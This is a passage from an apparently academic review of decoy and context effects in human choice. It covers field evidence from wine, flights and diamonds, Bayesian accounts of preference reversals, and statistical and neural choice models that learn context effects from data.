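Spektor and colleagues suggest a common cause, which is that people sometimes have only an imprecise impression of the options. The bikes from the first section can illustrate this. Bike B scores 6 for cheapness and 4 for lightness, its decoy D scores 5 and 3, and the competitor A scores 3 and 7. Suppose a buyer perceives every score with a random error that follows a bell curve.

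| Standard deviation of the error | B seems better than D on both scores | A seems better than D on both scores | D seems closer to B than to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | under 1% | almost always |
| 2 | 41% | 22% | 72% |

When the errors are small, the buyer usually sees that B dominates D and that A does not. When they are large, that contrast mostly disappears, but D still usually looks more like B than like A. D then looks like another bike of B's type rather than an inferior version of B, so the two compete for the same buyers. This would explain why people who choose a slightly inferior decoy would usually have chosen the target otherwise, as in the 19 studies of Frederick and colleagues.

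Blur alone does not obviously explain why swapping rows and columns matters, since the numbers are equally legible both ways. In the model proposed by Trueblood and colleagues (2022), repulsion occurs when people give too much of their attention to comparing dissimilar options. Suppose the target always beats the decoy, the competitor beats the decoy 70% of the time, and the target and competitor beat each other equally often. If people compare each pair equally often, the target collects more wins. But if they compare the competitor with the decoy more than about 1.4 times as often as the target with the decoy, the competitor collects more. A layout that changes which options people compare can therefore reverse the effect.

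Some of the evidence for these reversals has since weakened. When Rath and colleagues repeated the triangular arrangement with rectangles, they found no effect in either direction. Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment with bars also suggested no effect. The triangular arrangement may therefore remove the attraction effect for rectangles without reliably producing repulsion, though they still found an attraction effect when they used stars.

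Most of these studies also varied only one factor at a time, so they do not show how large the effect would be when several factors combine, as when a hurried user looks at photographs in a row.

### Wine, flights and diamonds

Shops combine all these complications and add far more options. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the attraction effect in 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. Loyalty cards recorded what each customer bought, and at what price, between August and October 2019. The researchers measured quality by average ratings from the wine app Vivino.

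The records did not list the wines each customer could have bought, so the researchers inferred them. If different customers bought wines X, Y and Z in the same shop on the same day, the researchers assumed that all three had been available to each customer. They left out wines with fewer than 1,000 purchases overall and kept only choice sets of 5 to 20 wines, which gave them 24,803 choice sets.

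They then selected 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better rated, and neither was chosen more than 75% of the time. For each choice set that contained such a pair, they averaged the prices and ratings of all the other wines and used this average as the decoy. Sometimes the cheaper wine dominated the decoy, sometimes the better-rated wine did, and sometimes neither did.

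When neither wine dominated the average, customers split very nearly 50:50 between the two. When the cheaper wine dominated it, that wine's estimated advantage in the regression was 0.08 on the Bradley–Terry scale, or a 52:48 split. When the better wine dominated it, the estimated advantage was 0.04, or 51:49. A target's advantage grew with the number of other wines it dominated. The effect was much weaker, and perhaps absent, among frequent wine buyers.

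The researchers inferred each choice set from that day's sales, so a wine that nobody bought is missing from the set even if it was on the shelf. The best decoys are options nobody wants, so the method tends to leave out the wines that should have the strongest effect. Conversely, a set may include wines that sold out before a given customer arrived. Both errors would probably make a real effect look smaller.

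Averaging creates another problem, because a wine can dominate the average without dominating any actual bottle. Suppose the target costs £6 and has a rating of 3.6, and the other two wines cost £5 and £9, with ratings of 3.4 and 3.7. Their average is £7 and 3.55, which is worse than the target on both price and rating. But the target dominates neither wine, because one is cheaper and the other is rated higher. The result for the share of wines that a target dominates partly addresses this problem, because that share is based on individual bottles.

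The wines were also not assigned to shops at random. A shop with a different range may have different customers, who might split differently between the same two wines even if nothing else were on the shelf. The regression controls for the size of the choice set, its prices and ratings, and weekends, but these only imperfectly capture differences between customers. Even a small difference between customers could matter when the effect is 1 or 2 points, and the narrow confidence intervals account only for sampling error.

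Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by running a large field experiment on a flight comparison website. They found no evidence of an attraction effect among the flights the site recommended. Flight prices and times are given as numbers, so this null result is not another case of pictures replacing numbers.

Diamonds are a more favourable case for the effect. Retailers describe them by price, weight and standard grades, so a buyer can tell when one stone dominates another. But such pairs are hard to find among thousands of stones. Wu and Cosguner (2020), in *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, estimated from an online retailer's sales that shoppers noticed a dominance relation only 11% to 25% of the time. When they did notice, the dominant diamond sold 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast.

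Wu and Cosguner inferred what shoppers noticed from sales patterns rather than observing it directly, using a model that jointly estimates the chance of noticing and its effect. A diamond that dominates others is also likely to be good value, and would sell faster for that reason alone, so the estimates depend on how well the model accounts for each stone's own price and grades. Still, the study makes it plausible that market effects can be small on average because most shoppers never compare the target with the decoy.

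### The size and sign to expect

We can compare these results by converting them to the Bradley–Terry scale, where the decoy in the first section's bike example shifted the utility gap by 0.41. A positive number means the decoy helped the target relative to the competitor.

| Setting | Shift toward the target |
|---|---|
| Gambles and televisions described only by numbers, on paper or in online panels | +0.8 to +1.0 |
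| The 1982 products, described by numbers | about +0.4 |
| The same kind of gambles with chances shown on wheels | 0 to +0.1 |
| Star shapes with a clearly dominated decoy | +0.15 |
| Wines in British shops | +0.04 to +0.08 |
| Films of equal appeal | 0, give or take 0.04 |
| Tasted, pictured or verbally described products | −0.1 on average |

When people choose from a short table of numbers, a modeller can expect a positive decoy effect large enough to reverse the ranking of two options that are fairly close in value. This is safest to expect when each option has its own row, people take their time, and almost nobody chooses the decoy. Placing the options in columns or imposing a tight deadline makes the effect smaller and its sign uncertain.

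For photographs, tastes, films and other options that people judge as a whole, the best starting guess is that there is no decoy effect. If a noticeable share of people choose the supposed decoy, it is probably acting as an ordinary substitute, and the target should lose more share than the competitor. In a large shop or on a website, the average effect is likely to be a percentage point or two at most, although it may be much larger for the few people who notice that the target is better than the decoy.

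A correction estimated in the wrong setting can therefore be worse than no correction. If a designer estimates a shift of 0.4 from tables of ratings and subtracts it from results for photographs, where the true shift is −0.1, the error grows from 0.1 to 0.5.

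## Gambles in which a preference reversal maximizes expected value

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that a decoy's influence may not be an error, although the corrections discussed so far subtract it as one. Someone who can only roughly calculate what the options are worth learns more about the target's value by seeing that it beats the decoy. Using this information improves their choices on average, without any change in their preferences.

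### Two imperfect sources

The argument concerns gambles, each with a chance p of winning a prize v and otherwise nothing. The chooser wants the gamble with the highest expected value, p × v, but has only two imperfect sources of information. One is a rough calculation for each gamble i:

M_i = p_i^α × U(v_i) + noise.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. U is the utility of the prize, and α allows the chooser to give the chance too much or too little weight. If α = 1 and U(v) = v, the calculation is right on average.

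The other source is a set of comparisons, R. The chooser compares each pair of gambles on chance and on prize, noting which is better or that the two are about equal. Three gambles give six comparisons, and each has a small probability of coming out at random. Seeing that a 40% chance beats a 30% chance is easier than seeing whether 40% of $25 beats 30% of $33. The comparisons can therefore contain information that the calculation has missed, as long as the two don't have the same errors.

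The chooser also knows what gambles are usually like, and picks the gamble i with the highest

E[p_i × v_i | M, R, usual gambles].

### Why beating a decoy is good news

Suppose the chooser knows only that the utilities of the target, competitor and decoy are independent draws from the same distribution. All six orders are equally likely, and the target beats the competitor in three of them. Now the chooser learns that the target beats the decoy. Three orders remain, and the target beats the competitor in two of them, so the probability that the target is better than the competitor rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the chooser also learns that the competitor beats the decoy, only two orders remain, and the probability returns to 1/2.

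With gambles, someone can learn more than this from the ranks on each attribute. Suppose each gamble's chance of winning is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and its prize is drawn independently and uniformly from $0 to $48. Among three gambles, from lowest to highest, the chances then average 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the prizes average $12, $24 and $36. The table shows each gamble's expected value for someone who knows only these ranks. The target has a better chance of winning than the competitor but a smaller prize.

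| Third gamble | Target | Competitor | Third gamble's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 × $16 = $10.67 | 1/3 × $32 = $10.67 | |
| Decoy worse than the target on both attributes, with a better chance than the competitor | 3/4 × $24 = $18 | 1/4 × $36 = $9 | $6 |
| Decoy worse than both gambles on both attributes | 3/4 × $24 = $18 | 1/2 × $36 = $18 | $3 |
| Extreme gamble that puts the target in the middle | 1/2 × $24 = $12 | 1/4 × $36 = $9 | $9 |
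| Unavailable gamble better than the target on both attributes, with a smaller prize than the competitor | 1/2 × $12 = $6 | 1/4 × $36 = $9 | $18 |

With the first decoy, the target is the better gamble five times out of six. Suppose the chooser's rough calculation nevertheless puts the target at $10 and the competitor at $12. A chooser who trusts the ranks and the calculation equally would average their estimates, get $14 for the target and $10.50 for the competitor, and take the target. If the calculation is accurate enough to get 90% of the weight, the estimates are $10.80 and $11.70, and the chooser takes the competitor. The full model combines the two sources exactly instead of averaging them, but there too the decoy changes the chooser's estimates without changing the gambles' true values.

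### The simulations

Howes and colleagues simulated billions of random choice sets. For every combination of calculations and comparisons, they recorded each gamble's average true value. A simulated chooser then looked up its own observations in this record and took the gamble with the highest average.

The attraction effect appeared whenever the calculations were noisy, grew with the noise, and disappeared when the calculations were exact. Errors in the comparisons shrank it. The middle option was chosen more often, as in the table, but the size of this compromise effect depended on which prizes were common. The similarity effect occurred because the target and its near copy split choices between them.

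Howes and colleagues also tested whether using the comparisons increases winnings. Their simulated prizes averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and a chooser who calculated perfectly earned 75.69 per choice. As the calculations became noisier, a chooser who also used comparisons lost less than one who used calculations alone. But this test strongly favours comparisons, because the prizes are so similar that someone who always took the best chance of winning, ignoring the prizes, would average 75.

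They then fitted the model to Wedell's 1991 experiment, in which people saw each pair of gambles with two opposing decoys. With σ, α and the rate of comparison errors adjusted to fit, the model reproduced how often people followed the decoy both times, went against it both times or chose the decoy itself, with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. When they fitted it only to how often people went against the decoys, it still predicted the right pattern but overestimated the attraction effect.

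The fitted model also reproduced the null result for the control decoy, which both gambles dominate, but the ranks alone do not explain this. Wedell's control decoy, such as the 30% chance of $18, had the same chance of winning as the competitor. In the simplified setting above, the ranks would then imply a value of $16 for the target and $12 for the competitor, as with an ordinary range decoy. The null result must therefore also depend on the noisy calculations, so it follows less directly from the argument than one would expect from the count of six orders.

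Phantom decoys, which people can see but not choose, are a harder test of the model. It predicts that a phantom better than the target will hurt the target, because the chooser sees the target lose to it. Howes and colleagues cite one experiment with gambles, by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, that found this. But in Pettibone and Wedell's 2007 experiments with consumer goods, phantoms more often helped the target. In one of them, 79 of 262 participants consistently moved toward the target, 27 consistently moved away, and the rest showed no clear pattern. A 2013 study found a difference that the model cannot represent, because a phantom helped the target when people knew in advance that the phantom was unavailable and hurt the target when they found out only after choosing.

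Howes and colleagues assumed that people make more comparison errors under time pressure. This assumption fitted an experiment in which the attraction and compromise effects weakened as viewing time fell from eight seconds to two. It also implies that the similarity effect should weaken under time pressure, but Spektor and colleagues describe experiments in which that effect took its usual form in fast choices and reversed in slow ones.

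### When one gamble is worth more

Most attraction experiments use options of about equal value, so people lose little or nothing by choosing the option the decoy favors. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) gave one gamble a higher expected value than the other. If people use decoys to resolve uncertainty, the attraction effect should fade as the gap in value grows and the better gamble becomes easier to recognize.

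In the first experiment, 47 people chose among gambles drawn as grids of coloured squares. They could view only one gamble at a time, for five seconds in total. The decoy shifted choices when the two main gambles were equal in expected value and when they differed by 3 points, for example 11 against 8. The effect was not significant at differences of 6 and 9 points.

The second experiment had no time limit, and the gambles differed in value by 0, 20, 100 or 300%. With written gambles, the effect fell steadily to about zero at 300%. With grids it also fell, but it was still significant at 300%, when one gamble was worth four times as much as the other. This result would fit the theory if grids make calculation harder, but the researchers did not measure how noisy people's calculations were. Some of these results depend on excluding people who often chose the decoy.

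Howes and colleagues predict the decline, but so do much simpler models. Suppose a decoy always shifts the utility gap by 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If two options are equal, moving the decoy from one to the other changes each option's share by 20 percentage points. If one option's utility is already 3 higher, the same move changes its share by only about 4 points.

The experiments also show that people sometimes choose the worse gamble when a decoy favors it. This is consistent with the theory, because a policy that is best on average can still lose in particular cases. But Farmer and colleagues showed every pair equally often with a decoy for each side, so within the experiment the decoy gave no information about which gamble was better. Choosing the gamble it favored could make sense only if people were applying expectations from outside the experiment. The stakes were also nominal,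 because participants received a flat payment or course credit, and they got no feedback.

### Options that are hard to compare

Economists have reached a similar explanation by assuming that some pairs are harder to compare than others. In Shubatt and Yang's *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), the chooser gets a noisy signal about each pair of options x and y:

s_xy = sign(v_x − v_y) + ε / √τ_xy.

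The signal indicates only which option is better, and it is more reliable when τ is higher. For options with several attributes, τ rises with the ratio of the overall difference in value to the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute. When one option dominates the other, no differences cancel out, so the ratio is at its maximum of 1.

With equal weights, bikes A and B from the first section are each worth 10 and the decoy D is worth 8. B beats D by one point on each attribute, so the ratio is 2/2 = 1. A is worse than D by 2 on cheapness and better by 4 on lightness, so the ratio is 2/6 = 0.33. The ratio for A and B is 0. The buyer clearly sees that B beats D, is less sure that A does, and learns nothing from comparing A with B. As in the count of six orders, this makes B the better bet. Shubatt and Yang prove that if two options are hard enough to compare, the buyer will usually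 pick the one that is easier to compare with an inferior third, even if that option is slightly worse than its rival.

Natenzon developed a related model of Bayesian choice in 2019. Shubatt and Yang add a rule that predicts from the attributes which pairs will be hard to compare. Their rule explains Wedell's control result, because a decoy that both gambles dominate has a ratio of 1 with each of them and so gives neither an advantage. It also fits the proposal by Rath and colleagues that a decoy works when it clearly loses to the target and is hard to compare with the competitor. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on repeated questions when the trade-off was hardest than when it was easiest. Those experiments tested pairwise choices and valuations but did not include decoys.

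### Noise late in the decision

In 2016, Tsetsos and colleagues proposed a different benefit, for people whose errors arise late, when they combine the attributes into an overall judgement. In their account, selective integration, people give less weight to an option's score on any attribute where it loses. Suppose one option scores 7, 7 and 3 on three attributes and another scores 5, 5 and 6. Their totals are 17 and 16, so a small error could reverse their order. If the chooser halves every losing score, the totals become 15.5 and 11, and the same error would no longer reverse it. But the chooser will sometimes wrongly reject an option that loses narrowly on most attributes and wins by a lot on one.

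If people do this to protect themselves against noise, those with noisier choices should discount losing scores more. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports that they do, with a correlation above 0.43 across participants. Simulations indicated that this correlation was not an artefact of the model-fitting procedure. The theory of Howes and colleagues also needs evidence of this kind, which links the strength of a bias to the limitation that would justify it.

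### What the other options say about the market

In Ahmad and Yu's *A Rational Model for Individual Differences in Preference Choice* (2015), people learn from the available options how the market trades one attribute against another. Suppose a professor is undecided between two applicants from an unfamiliar country. The first has a test score of 290 and a grade of 90, and the second has 300 and 80. A third applicant with 290 and 130 shows that a 10-point lead in grades is small, so the professor now prefers the second applicant to the first. The model combines this market exchange rate with a personal one that people learn from what they consume. A learner using the model would have to separate the two, because only the personal rate belongs to the individual. Ahmad and Yu acknowledge that their model makes the wrong prediction for phantom decoys that people know are unavailable. The model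 also implies that inexperienced consumers should show the strongest attraction effect, but some research has found that they show a weaker one.

Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, give up fixed utilities altogether. Their agent remembers which option turned out best in which kind of choice set, and judges an option by averaging over the kinds of set it might now be facing. They illustrate this with a diner who prefers salmon to steak until the waiter mentions frog legs, which suggest a good kitchen. If salmon scores 0.7 and steak 0.3 in cheap restaurants, and the reverse in good ones, a diner who thinks there is a 30% chance that this restaurant is cheap values them at

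salmon: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42
steak: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

This model and that of Howes and colleagues are both Bayesian and produce reversals, but a preference learner would have to recover different things in each. In the Howes model, each gamble has a value that the chooser perceives poorly, whereas in this model steak has no value apart from a context, unless the learner treats steak in a good restaurant and steak in a cheap one as separate options.

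### How much depends on the assumed gambles

Howes and colleagues' result requires some options to be better overall than others. If better chances always came with proportionately smaller prizes, every gamble would have the same expected value, and beating a decoy on one attribute would not be evidence of higher overall value. In their simulations, a negative correlation between chances and prizes made little difference until it was stronger than about −0.9. The effect then shrank quickly and reversed at −1. The assumption is therefore fairly safe for gambles, but it could fail in a competitive market where nearly every product is priced according to its quality, or where a seller adds decoys on purpose, because the decoy then shows which product the seller wants to sell.

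Repulsion is possible if people expect options of the same type to be similar in quality, which could explain the spring-water result in the previous section. But this explanation assumes the options are related rather than independent, and the theory can't predict the direction of the effect if researchers choose the prior to fit the result. They would need to measure beforehand how closely people think the options are related.

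Layout is harder to explain. A table that makes comparisons more difficult should weaken the attraction and compromise effects. However, Howes and colleagues use a single error rate for all comparisons, which gives no obvious reason why swapping rows and columns should reverse the compromise effect. One could assume different error rates for different pairs, but the layout would have to determine those rates in advance.

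The results with wheels, described in the previous section, are probably the clearest problem for the theory. Reading a probability from a shaded wheel should make calculation noisier, but people could still see that the decoy was worse than the target. The theory therefore predicts a stronger attraction effect with wheels than with numbers, but Frederick and colleagues found almost no effect with wheels.

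### Reversals in ethical choices

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested whether decoys also affect choices about other people's welfare. They first repeated Wedell's experiment with 150 students. Another 51 students saw the same numbers presented as rescue plans after a hurricane, such as a 40% chance of saving 25 people or a 30% chance of saving 33. Most students chose the same main option whichever one the decoy favoured. For the pairs where students switched between the two main options, the table shows how often they chose the one the decoy favoured.

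| Decoy | Gambles | Rescue plans |
|---|---|---|
| Range or frequency | 66% | 84% |
| Range-frequency | 57% | 76% |
| Control, dominated by both options | 45% | 33% |

An appendix casts doubt on the rescue-plan result. Contrary to the main text, it lists slightly more switches toward the target with the control decoy than with the other decoys.

Two larger online experiments used dilemmas described partly in words, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail or whether to pay more for a laptop from a company that treats its workers well. Decoys worked in some dilemmas but not others. In the first experiment, most people who switched in the laptop question switched away from the option the decoy was meant to favor. After Hao and Lewis widened the price differences, 93% of those who switched chose the option that a range or frequency decoy was meant to favor.

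Part of the variation arose because people disagreed about which option was better. Hao and Lewis assumed that robbing someone to help a sick child was more forgivable than doing so to help a sick parent. For anyone who thinks the opposite, the intended decoy dominates the intended target. A simulation based on the rankings of 57 people reproduced some of the differences between dilemmas. A preference learner therefore needs some information about a person's values before it can label an option as a decoy.

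Moral judgements can also reverse without a third option. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found that which of two actions people judged more moral could depend on whether they evaluated the actions together or separately, and on how they gave their answers. The model of Howes and colleagues does not address these reversals.

### Could be rational, or is

Howes and colleagues conclude that preference reversals are evidence that people maximize value within their limits, but their simulations support only the weaker claim that someone with these limits and expectations would do well to behave this way. They note that many cruder methods would also produce reversals and still improve choices, and the deliberation models described earlier may be among them. This makes the theory compatible with a lot of evidence, but it also means that a reversal cannot show whether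 the person weighed the information correctly.

Correct weighing requires people to allow for their own noise, and they may not. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* proposes that people fail to do so and that this causes errors in reasoning.

In Hao and Lewis's gamble experiment, people who followed the decoys more often also chose gambles with higher expected value, but this correlation would appear even if decoys gave people no useful information. The target and competitor were always worth about the same, roughly $10, so people lost value mainly by choosing the decoy. Anyone who chose the decoy in a pair could not also count as having followed it to both targets, so careless participants would score low on both measures.

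### What a learner could infer

If the theory is right, a stable utility exists and the decoys can help to measure it. In a simplified case with no random variation, a decoy adds 0.41 to the target's apparent utility. Someone who chooses bike A when only A and B are offered reveals only that they value A more. If they still choose A when a decoy favours B, A's utility must exceed B's by more than 0.41. If they choose whichever bike the decoy favours, the gap must be smaller than 0.41. Choices made with opposing decoys therefore give some information about how much better A is.

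The size of the shift also indicates how noisy a person's calculations are, because people with noisier calculations should reverse more often. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60:40 split could mean a small difference in value or a larger one that the person perceives poorly. Reversals could help distinguish these cases, but they aren't enough alone, because people also reverse less when they make more comparison errors. A learner could estimate those errors from questions in which one option plainly dominates another.

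All of this requires a learner that can compute the model quickly. Howes and colleagues needed at least a billion simulated choice sets to value three gambles, so De Peuter and colleagues use a neural network to approximate their version. The theory must also be right about the people in question, which can be tested. If reversals come from noisy calculation, they should mostly disappear when someone who wants to maximize expected value can see each gamble's expected value on the screen. If they persist, the learner should not attribute them to someone making the best of rough estimates.

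## Choice models that learn context effects from data

All the models so far begin with an idea about how people choose. A learner can instead add parameters that let an option's utility depend on the rest of the choice set, and estimate them from a large record of choices. If people show no context effects, the extra parameters should be close to zero, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model.

The most general version gives every option a separate utility in every choice set:

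P(a | C) = exp(u(a | C)) / Σ exp(u(b | C)), with the sum running over every option b in C.

Economists call this the universal logit. It can reproduce any choice probabilities, so it predicts nothing about a choice set missing from the data. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) gives a formula for its number of free parameters, which is 129 for six options and over nine million for 20, compared with 5 and 19 for a Bradley–Terry model. Each model below restricts the universal logit in a different way.

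### Push and pull between options

An option's utility in a choice set can contain its own value, the effect of each other option on it, the effect of each pair of other options, and so on. Seshadri and colleagues keep the effects of single options and drop everything involving pairs or larger groups. In their context-dependent random utility model,

u(a | C) = Σ u_ab, with the sum running over every other option b in C.

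The number u_ab is how much b's presence raises or lowers a's utility. The pairwise numbers already include a's own value, so the model has no separate term for it. The model has 29 free parameters for six options and 379 for 20 options.

For the bikes from the first section, suppose buyers split 50:50 between A and B, and 60:40 in favour of B among those who don't take the decoy D. The model fits this with u_BA = u_AB and u_BD − u_AD = 0.41. But a learner that has only seen choices from all three bikes cannot find these values. Its data fix only the total:

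(u_BA − u_AB) + (u_BD − u_AD) = 0.41.

Perhaps B is the better bike and D has no effect, or the bikes are tied and D accounts for all of B's advantage, or B is worse by 1 and D adds 1.41. Seshadri and colleagues prove that whenever all the choice sets have the same number of options, the model is not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values fit equally well however much data there is. We therefore cannot learn from pairwise comparisons alone how a third option would affect choices. The model is identifiable if the data include choices from every possible set of each of two sizes, provided at least one of those sizes is neither two nor the total number of options.

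The researchers fitted the model to 5,029 commuting choices and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco area, and rejected IIA with a p-value of about one in ten million. The model also predicted held-out choices better than mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, which allow for differences between people but not for context effects. This makes stable differences between people a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule them out, because the transport options available to a traveller are probably correlated with other facts about that traveller.

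Their simulations also suggest some caution about reports that IIA fails in many datasets. When IIA was true, a test against the pairwise model rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should. But a test against the universal logit, even with only six options, rejected it far too often unless the sample was very large.

Modelling pairwise effects takes many parameters when there are many options. In another dataset, people saw three nature photographs at a time and picked the one least like the other two. With 120 photographs, the full model has 14,279 free parameters, but the dataset had only 3,355 choices. Seshadri and colleagues therefore gave each photograph two short vectors, one for how it responds to others and one for how it affects them, and multiplied one photograph's response vector by another's effect vector to get u_ab. This takes 480 parameters when each vector has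 two numbers. Such low-rank versions predicted held-out choices much better than the full model. Neither version can predict choices involving a photograph that was not in the training data, because the parameters are specific to the photographs in it.

### Comparing only what stands out

A model that works from attributes can score options it has never seen. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that someone comparing two options looks only at the t attributes on which they differ most:

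P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w_k × (x_ik − x_jk))), with the sum running over those t attributes.

Here x_ik is option i's score on attribute k, and w_k is that attribute's weight. The model adds only one parameter, t, to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with attributes.

Even so, the model can produce choices that go round in a circle. Take three bikes, equal weights and t = 1:

| Bike | Cheapness | Lightness | Comfort | Total |
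|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

X usually beats Y because it is much cheaper, Y beats Z because it is much lighter, and Z beats X because it is much more comfortable. Bower and Balzano still assume one true ranking based on all the attributes, which here is X, Y, Z. People would give this ranking if they considered every option at once.

Their main test used judgements of how compact US legislative districts look on a map. In one trio, people picked the first district over the second every time and the second over the third 67% of the time, but the first over the third only 70% of the time. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the last figure would have to be the highest. The researchers trained on 5,150 pairwise comparisons and predicted how people would rank longer lists of districts. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 means the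 same order and 0 means no relation. Their model averaged 0.35 over seven test sets and beat the Bradley–Terry model with the same attributes, which averaged 0.21, on six of them.

Some of this gain may not come from context. A neural network that gives each district a fixed utility averaged 0.28, so making utility a more complicated function of the attributes was enough to produce about half of the improvement. On a second dataset, in which people compared two shoes on qualities such as sportiness and comfort, the salient-features model was within two percentage points of the Bradley–Terry model on all eight tests.

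### Letting the average option shift the weights

Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit, from *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, uses every attribute but lets the weights depend on what is on offer:

u(i | C) = (θ + M × m_C) · x_i.

Here x_i is the list of option i's attributes, m_C is the average of those lists over the choice set, and θ is the list of base weights. Each entry of the matrix M measures how much a higher average on one attribute changes the weight of that attribute or another. With d attributes, the model has d² + d parameters.

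A single non-zero entry of M is enough to produce an attraction effect. For example, the weight on cheapness can stay at 1 while the weight on lightness is 0.109 + 0.162 × the average lightness of the bikes on offer. With the scores from the first section, this gives the following results for bikes A, B and D.

| | A and B | A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Average lightness | 5.5 | 4.67 |
| Weight on lightness | 1.00 | 0.865 |
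| Utility of A | 3 + 7 × 1.00 = 10.00 | 3 + 7 × 0.865 = 9.06 |
| Utility of B | 6 + 4 × 1.00 = 10.00 | 6 + 4 × 0.865 = 9.46 |
| Utility of D | | 5 + 3 × 0.865 = 7.60 |
| Shares of A, B and D | 50%, 50% | 37%, 55%, 8% |

The heavy decoy lowers the average lightness, which makes lightness count for less and raises the share of B, the heavier of the two original bikes, from 50% to 55%. This violates regularity, and the effect does not depend on dominance.

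The same simplicity limits the model. The third bike's effect on the odds between A and B is a linear function of its scores, and is zero when it lies halfway between them. Suppose a bike one point worse than B on both scores helps B, and a bike one point worse than A on both scores helps A. Then a bike one point *better* than B on both scores must also help B, but Dumbalska and colleagues found the opposite in the rental-property experiment. Bike S, the near copy of A, must also help A, which reverses the similarity effect. So with these two attributes, no choice of M passes the joint test that the deliberation models were built for. Tomlinson and Benson read positive self-effects, like the one in the example, as a sign of attraction and negative ones as a sign of similarity. They leave effects that depend on how several options relate to one another, such as the compromise effect, to future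 work.

Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, object that the model treats any two choice sets with the same average alike. Their own model learns separate functions for the attribute weights, the comparisons between options and each option's position on the screen. They show the need for such a model using data from 647 people who chose among online sellers described by price and reputation. In one market, 45% chose one seller and 40% chose another. In a market with different competitors, the same two sellers got 25% and 53%. This is a shift of 0.87 on the Bradley–Terry scale, about twice the effect in the bike example.

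### What turned up in real choices

Tomlinson and Benson fitted their model to 20 real datasets. Seven covered products, hotels and district shapes, and 13 recorded whom people contacted in email, text-message and other networks. The model fitted significantly better than a Bradley–Terry model with the same attributes in 17 datasets, and it ranked the chosen option significantly higher on held-out choices in 11. The improvement in ranking varied a great deal. On a scale from 0 (the chosen option is always ranked first) to 1 (it is always ranked last), the score fell from 0.386 to 0.380 for hotel bookings on Expedia and from 0.189 to 0.144 for a network of Bitcoin traders.

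The hotel data contain several plausible context effects. People shown hotels with more stars were less put off by high prices, and so were people shown more hotels on promotion. But Expedia's results depend on what the user searched for. Someone looking for luxury is shown hotels with more stars and also minds high prices less, so the star pattern could appear even if the list itself has no influence.

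Context effects learned from data can be misleading, as a survey about cars shows. The strongest effects were that people liked trucks more when the set contained more trucks, and likewise for vans and station wagons. These effects were so large that Tomlinson and Benson checked the original description of the survey. Its designers had offered each household vehicles similar to the one it already planned to buy, so households that already wanted trucks were shown more of them.

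The sushi data provide the best test, because 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds drawn at random. Those who saw oilier selections had a stronger aversion to oily sushi (p ≈ 10⁻⁶). But the effect is small, because the average oiliness of ten random kinds varies by only about 0.3 standard deviations, which changes the weight on oiliness by about 0.08. The full model predicted held-out choices no better than Bradley–Terry.

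Random selection also doesn't rule out a mistake in the shape of the utility function. Suppose everyone has a fixed preference for moderately oily sushi, so that more oil improves lean kinds but makes oily kinds worse. If a model assumes that utility is linear in oiliness, its estimated weight on oiliness will fall as the available options get oilier, even though nobody's taste depends on the options. Slightly wrong choice models caused the same problem in the experiments on decision by sampling.

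With pairwise comparisons the two explanations can be impossible to tell apart. For two options, the average lightness times the difference in lightness is half the difference of the squares. The bike model above therefore makes exactly the same predictions for every pair as a context-free model in which a bike's utility is

cheapness + 0.109 × lightness + 0.081 × lightness².

The two models disagree only when a third bike is added. The context-free model still predicts an even split between A and B, while the context-dependent model predicts 40:60. To test for a context effect, researchers should therefore give the context-free model curved utilities before comparing the two models, and should collect some choices from larger sets.

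The number of attributes also affects whether an improvement in fit is significant. On the district comparisons, Tomlinson and Benson's model had 729 extra parameters when it used all 27 attributes, and the improvement was not significant. With the six most useful attributes, it had 36 extra parameters, and an improvement of similar size was highly significant. Because each comparison involves only two districts, even that result may reflect curvature.

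### Neural networks that read the whole choice set

Neural networks remove the straight lines. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, proposed two designs:

- **First evaluate, then aggregate.** u(i | C) = U₀(x_i) + the average of U₁(x_i, x_j) over the other options j. This resembles the push–pull model, except that a network computes each push from the two options' attributes, so it also works for new options.
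- **First aggregate, then evaluate.** u(i | C) = U(x_i, m), where m is the average of φ(x_j) over the choice set. Both φ and U are networks. The linear context logit is the special case in which φ leaves the attributes unchanged and U has the simple form given earlier.

Because φ can also record squares or other functions of the attributes, the second design can distinguish choice sets that have the same average.

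Pfannschmidt and colleagues tested both designs on tasks where the learner has to pick a subset of the options. One artificial task was to find all the points that no other point dominates, which requires comparing the points with one another. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly chosen options, the two designs scored 0.94 and 0.91, while the best context-free method scored 0.61. The differences were smaller on real data. On Expedia bookings, the two designs scored 0.18 and 0.20, and the best context-free method scored 0.16. On one set of web-search results, both designs scored 0.46, and the best context-free method scored 0.44. The researchers concluded that the real datasets contain only limited context dependence.

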